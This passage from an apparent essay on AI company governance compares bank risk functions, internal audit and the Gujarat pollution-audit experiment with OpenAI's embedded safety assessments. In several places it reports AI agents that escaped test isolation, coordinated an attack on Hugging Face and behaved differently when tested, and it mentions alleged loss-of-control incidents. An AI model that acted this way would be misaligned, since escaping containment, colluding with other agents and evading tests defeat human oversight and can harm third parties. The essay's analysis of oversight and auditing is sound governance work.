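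The study measured a bank's risk by how far its shares fell on the worst 5% of trading days each year. Banks with a higher score on the index before the crisis had smaller falls, fewer bad loans and better returns during it. Over the whole sixteen years, a higher score in one year went with lower risk in the next. The index includes pay, which is a fair sign of who wins arguments inside a bank. An officer who earns a tenth of what the head of trading earns will probably struggle to stop a profitable trade, whoever she reports to.

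Neither study proves that the reporting line or the strong risk function caused the better results. A cautious bank may give its risk officer more power and also make fewer risky loans, in which case the officer's power explains only part of the results. Ellul and Yerramilli could adjust for lasting differences between banks, but not for a new chief executive who changed both the officer's power and the bank's lending at once. Aebi and colleagues studied a single crisis, and share returns measure how shareholders fared, not how much harm the bank did to everyone else.

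The comparison with AI companies is also rough. Banks have decades of data on defaults, and a bad loan shows up in the accounts, whereas a safety team may have to argue about a harm that has never happened. Government examiners also inspect banks, so a risk officer who finds a problem knows that someone outside may find it too. A chief risk officer is a senior executive, while Korbak, Wang and Balesni were researchers several levels below the board. They had much less standing, which made it harder to lose an argument and carry on in their jobs.

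Even so, the studies are a reason to prefer a head of safety who reports to the board over one who reports only to research. Since the crisis, Federal Reserve rules have required the largest American banks to have their chief risk officer report directly to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. At an AI company, the same dual reporting would let the head of safety work with the researchers every day while a board committee set her pay and had to approve her dismissal.

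### Evidence that would settle the question

The most useful figures would be the share of serious problems known to staff that reached an outside director before causing harm, and how long they took to get there. A company could work these out after each incident by asking who knew first and tracing the warning upward.

Companies could also publish how many reports each channel received, how many concerned an executive, how many the directors read in full, and what changed as a result. From 2027, California's attorney general must publish an anonymized yearly summary of employees' reports to the state under SB 53. Comparing that summary with internal figures would show whether people trusted the state more than their own company. A low count could mean that little was going wrong or that people were scared to report. An anonymous survey, run by someone who doesn't work for management, could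 help tell these apart by asking staff whether they had seen something they thought a director should know and what they did about it.

To measure retaliation, researchers would also have to compare people who used a channel with colleagues in similar jobs who did not, tracking both groups' pay, promotions and departures for perhaps two years. Only a few hundred people do safety work at each company, and few of them will file a report, so the companies would have to pool their records to get a meaningful answer.

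## Do auditors and outside assessors loosen executives' hold on information?

Auditors and outside assessors look for problems even when no employee has been worried enough to report one, and directors can read their findings without an executive summarising them first. How much this helps depends on who hires and pays the auditors and assessors, and who decides what they see.

### Internal audit

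In the Three Lines Model, internal auditors are the third line, after the engineers who build an AI model and the safety staff who challenge them. Auditors usually report to the board through its audit committee. They don't build, test or approve models, so they can check the work of engineers and safety staff without having to judge work they did themselves.

Suppose safety staff report that a model broke into a simulated network in 3 of 100 attempts. An auditor could check this without rerunning the test. She would look in the logs to see whether there were 100 attempts, ask why any run was excluded, and compare the slide shown to directors with the original write-up. Much of this takes patience more than expertise in machine learning.

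Schuett thinks internal auditors could find risk practices that don't work and give directors a more accurate picture of the danger. They could also be a contact for whistleblowers, such as a tester who distrusts her managers and has never met a director. Studies he cites from other industries link internal audit to stronger controls, less fraud and better financial results, though this may be partly because well-run companies are more likely to pay for good auditors.

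He himself objects that audits slow people down, that they are only as good as the auditors' ability to recognise a bad practice, and that senior management can capture the auditors. If the chief executive sets the audit team's budget or can dismiss its head, the head has much the same problem as the safety staff. An auditor who hopes for a management job later also has a reason to soften criticism of managers. A board committee can reduce the danger by deciding the head's pay and dismissal, though it can't do much about friendships between auditors and managers.

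Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, discuss the practical choices, starting with what to audit. An audit of a model checks whether its safety tests and safeguards are sound. An audit of the systems around it covers things like access controls, monitoring and incident response. An audit of governance covers who approves a release and whether bad news reaches the people who need it.

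They rate audits of models as the most direct check on dangerous abilities, but the most expensive, the most disruptive to releases and the quickest to go out of date, because attackers keep finding new ways around safeguards. Audits of governance are cheap, stay valid for longer and are the most useful kind for dealing with executive dominance. Before the attack on Hugging Face, an audit of OpenAI's systems might have found that supposedly isolated agents could exchange messages. A governance audit could have checked whether anyone above the incident responders had to review their advice not to stop the test. But an audit that covered only governance could find that a reporting procedure was sound even if the test results it delivered to the board were wrong, so the three kinds work better together.

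How often to audit also depends on what is being audited. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a yearly audit of safeguards would miss most releases. A yearly check of who has the authority to approve releases might be enough.

A company can employ its auditors, hire an outside firm, or appoint its own head of audit and bring in outside specialists. Gomez and colleagues consider the mixed arrangement the most flexible, because employees can handle the most sensitive material while outsiders add credibility. The head of audit proposes what to examine, and the board approves the plan. This takes away some of executives' control over the agenda, as long as they don't write the plan themselves.

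Executives have the most to lose over what auditors are allowed to see. They can easily share policies, organisation charts and internal reports they have already approved. Staff interviews, incident records and raw logs are much more likely to contradict an executive's account. They are also more sensitive, so Gomez and colleagues suggest giving auditors different levels of access, having them work in a controlled "clean room", and limiting how long they have access and how much they can retrieve. With these precautions available, general security concerns are a weak reason to refuse an auditor the logs.

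So far, there is little evidence that outside checks on AI developers go beyond particular models and security certificates to cover how a whole company manages risk. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to make someone responsible for assessing their risk management and to report the results to the board or a similar body, but each company chooses who does the assessing.

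### What happens when companies choose their own auditors

The best evidence on this comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Highly polluting plants there had to have regular environmental audits, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system on 473 plants over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

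The researchers randomly chose about half the plants, assigned auditors to them at random, and paid those auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Other engineers repeated some of the auditors' readings to check them. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants broke the legal limit for particulates (tiny particles of soot and dust). The researchers' own measurements put the true share at 59%. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to pass a reading that was really over the limit. The plants they audited then cut their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations, which shows that honest reports changed the plants' behavior as well as what the regulator knew.

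The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell whether the payment, the random assignment or the repeat readings mattered most. AI assessors also have a harder job than someone measuring emissions from a chimney. Two honest experts may disagree about whether a model is deceptive, so a biased assessor could pass off a slanted judgment as honest disagreement. If anything, this makes the choice of assessor matter more. Some AI findings can still be rechecked, such as whether an agent left its test environment or whether a safeguard stopped a known attack.

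Financial auditors have a similar conflict of interest. In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services, so Andersen risked losing $52 million a year if it challenged Enron's accounts. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act later barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. Audit committees at listed companies now hire the auditors, so the executives who prepare the accounts no longer formally choose who checks them, though the company still pays. An AI company's safety committee could hire outside assessors in the same way.

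### Six days at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let in two people from METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they initially had two days on site. OpenAI then invited them back twice, bringing the total to six days.

They learned a good deal in that time. METR's findings, published in August 2026, describe about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, with about 700 of the agents joining the attack. But three people could not read all of that in six days, since even eight hours of reading a day would have given them only about seven seconds per item.

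They had AI agents do much of the analysis instead. They acknowledged in their report that these agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", and Greenblatt wrote that the results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The investigators could establish the outline of the attack with some confidence, but they could easily have missed a rare and important message. Their published work also did not establish when the Safety and Security Committee had heard about the earlier escapes. An investigator would need executives' emails and the committee's papers, as well as the agents' messages, to find out.

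The visit shows that a company's executives can limit an investigation by restricting the time investigators have to read documents, even if they hide none. The visit also depended on cooperation from staff, which may be harder to get now that OpenAI has dismissed its technical contact for METR.

### OpenAI's embedded assessments

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the usual outside test of a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier. Such a test also reveals little about a company's monitoring and other controls, and some models behave differently when they detect a test.

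In September 2026, Sam Altman pledged to give embedded evaluators employee-level access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors, which were Apollo Research, METR, the non-profit research laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appears much more restrictive than Altman promised.

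OpenAI agrees on the scope of the work with each assessor, and that scope varies a lot. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside the company for four months. They will examine whether training encourages models to undermine their developers' control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect it from the models' reasoning. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. According to OpenAI's description, quoted by thezvi, METR sets its own priorities within that run. But Mother Jones found a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that the work would be less extensive than METR had proposed.

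Goodfire's task is closer to consulting. It will help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings. This may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it does little to give directors an independent opinion.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of what assessors may see. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' unedited reasoning. They can also read selected safety evaluations and many transcripts from earlier runs. Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to agree.

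Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. This makes refusing riskier for OpenAI, because a director who reads that the company withheld a particular week's logs knows to ask for them. Publishing this helps less with evidence that Transluce has no reason to suspect exists.

Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible or poses security risks, or to protect intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unfavourable. This rule is sensible, but only OpenAI knows what it has withheld, so Apollo would struggle to prove a breach.

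The limits on conversations with staff are the most troubling part. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must bring OpenAI in before having a substantive conversation, according to an NPR story republished by Head Topics, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. A tester who distrusted her managers could not tell Apollo about a concern without the company finding out.

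Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to OpenAI employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that this kind of work has no established standards yet. If OpenAI refuses to attest to something an employee told Apollo, Apollo can publicly report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

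Transluce takes disagreements over access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI first, and can then go to executives and the Safety and Security Committee. If that doesn't work, it can also go to the committee directly. This is an improvement on what safety staff have, because executives can't lawfully stop the complaint under the agreement or threaten to fire the person making it. The committee's members are part-time, but they would have to rule quickly to be of any use in a six-week pilot.

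OpenAI sees Transluce's report before publication and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are often its newest. The public will therefore learn the least about the models most relevant to an incident like the one in July. OpenAI can ask Apollo for similar redactions, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Both assessors can tell readers how the redactions affected their conclusions.

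However, the Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. This is the agreement's most useful term for limiting executive dominance. Directors will have an account of OpenAI's safety evaluations that no executive wrote, condensed or edited, and at least one of them, Paul Christiano, has the expertise to read it critically. The report will still be less useful to them than the direct knowledge in the economists' release example, because OpenAI helped choose the evidence behind it.

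### Assessors who depend on access

Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest in the Gujarat audits, but an assessor can also depend on a company for access. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but haven't settled the details. If OpenAI dislikes an assessor's report, it can offer less access next time without dismissing the assessor. For a laboratory that exists to study advanced models, that could be as serious as losing a fee.

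OpenAI also approves each Transluce staff member who takes part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is reasonable, especially after prosecutors accused an OpenAI engineer of spying on executives. It would be safer for a director on the committee to hear any objection to a particular assessor, so that an executive couldn't reject a persistent critic by calling her a security risk.

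OpenAI's protocol provides for conflict disclosures and "cool off periods". Such periods usually make a reviewer wait before taking a job with the company she has just reviewed, which matters in a small field where people often move between laboratories and evaluators. The rules may need to cover ownership too, because a company that might one day sell itself to OpenAI has a reason not to embarrass it, whatever its researchers intend. thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

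The table compares these arrangements with internal audit and the two systems in Gujarat.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessors | Who decides what they examine | Who receives the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | The board, if it controls the hiring and dismissal of the head | Auditors, under a plan the board approves | The board, directly |
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The regulator's rules | The regulator |
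| Gujarat, experiment | Random assignment | The regulator's rules, with repeat readings | The regulator |
| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI | Apollo, within agreed claims, models and periods | The public, after possible redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff | Transluce, but OpenAI approves its access | The Safety and Security Committee in full; the public after possible redactions |

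Early signs suggest that the limits may affect the results. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Researchers at Nightingale said Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding as a result. An inconclusive report would still be more honest than a reassuring one based on too little evidence, but directors should not treat it as a sign that the models are safe.

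### Anthropic's pledge and outside requirements

Anthropic promised embedded evaluators with employee-level access before OpenAI did, going much further than the outside review of procedure in Anthropic's 2025 safety policy. As worded, the promise would let Anthropic's assessors see far more than OpenAI's, but Altman's promise was just as broad before OpenAI narrowed it in contracts. Anthropic should therefore get credit for better access only once its assessors confirm they have it. They should be able to read internal messages, speak to staff the company didn't pick, and give the outside directors an unedited report. Sending the report to the Long-Term Benefit Trust as well would help its trustees, who don't have a director's right to records.

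GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, offers a useful standard for both companies. It recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate problems. Assessors would examine the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, the permissions and security controls on those agents, and the models' alignment. OpenAI's pilot touches on some of this, but six weeks or even four months is too short to count as continuous oversight.

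ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI linking the pilot to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which OpenAI agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the accord on 29 September 2026. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. thezvi notes that OpenAI mentioned the accord instead of Altman's stronger pledge, and worries that the company is retreating to the easier promise.

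The accord's combination of an auditor and a board committee could work well if the committee hires the auditor and reads the full report. If executives choose the auditor and present the findings to the committee, the committee would get a second report but not an independent source of information.

Under an audit law such as Illinois's SB 315, a company can't cancel an audit because it expects a bad result. But the law also required audits of Gujarat's factories, and the auditors still passed most of the plants that were breaking the limit. To get honest reports, the state probably has to change the auditors' incentives too. It could assign auditors from an approved list, pay them from a fund that all developers contribute to, and have a second team recheck a sample of their work.

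A lawsuit can force a company to disclose evidence it hasn't offered to any assessor. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A court can order OpenAI to hand over relevant documents, whereas Transluce can only publish that OpenAI refused. But a lawsuit usually comes after the harm and can take years, so it can't replace someone who reads the logs before a release.

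### Results that would show the checks work

The most direct test is whether assessors tell directors about serious problems that executives had not already reported. The Safety and Security Committee could count these problems without revealing secrets. It should also record what happened after each one was reported, because a finding that delays a release or changes a safeguard is much better evidence than one that only appears in the minutes.

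If assessors found nothing new, that could mean that executives were already candid or that the assessors saw too little. A company could tell these apart by planting problems for the assessors to find. Suppose OpenAI's internal auditors took 50 transcripts in which an agent had broken its rules and mixed them with thousands of ordinary ones before giving them all to the assessors. If the assessors found 45 of the 50, their report that the rest were clean would deserve some trust, but if they found only ten, it would deserve very little. The auditors would have to keep the list of planted transcripts from everyone whose work was under review.

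If the list of California's 80 alleged incidents becomes public, assessors could also check how many fell within the runs and periods they examined, and how many of those they had found. Any incidents outside the agreed scope would show what they missed because of that limit.

The Gujarat method would also work here on a small scale. Several AI companies could pay into a common fund and let an independent body randomly assign assessors to some of their models, while the companies chose assessors for the rest. A second team would then recheck a sample from both groups. If the company-chosen assessors missed no more than the randomly assigned ones, worries about their independence would look exaggerated. If they passed far more models that failed the recheck, directors would have good reason to stop letting executives choose who examines their work.
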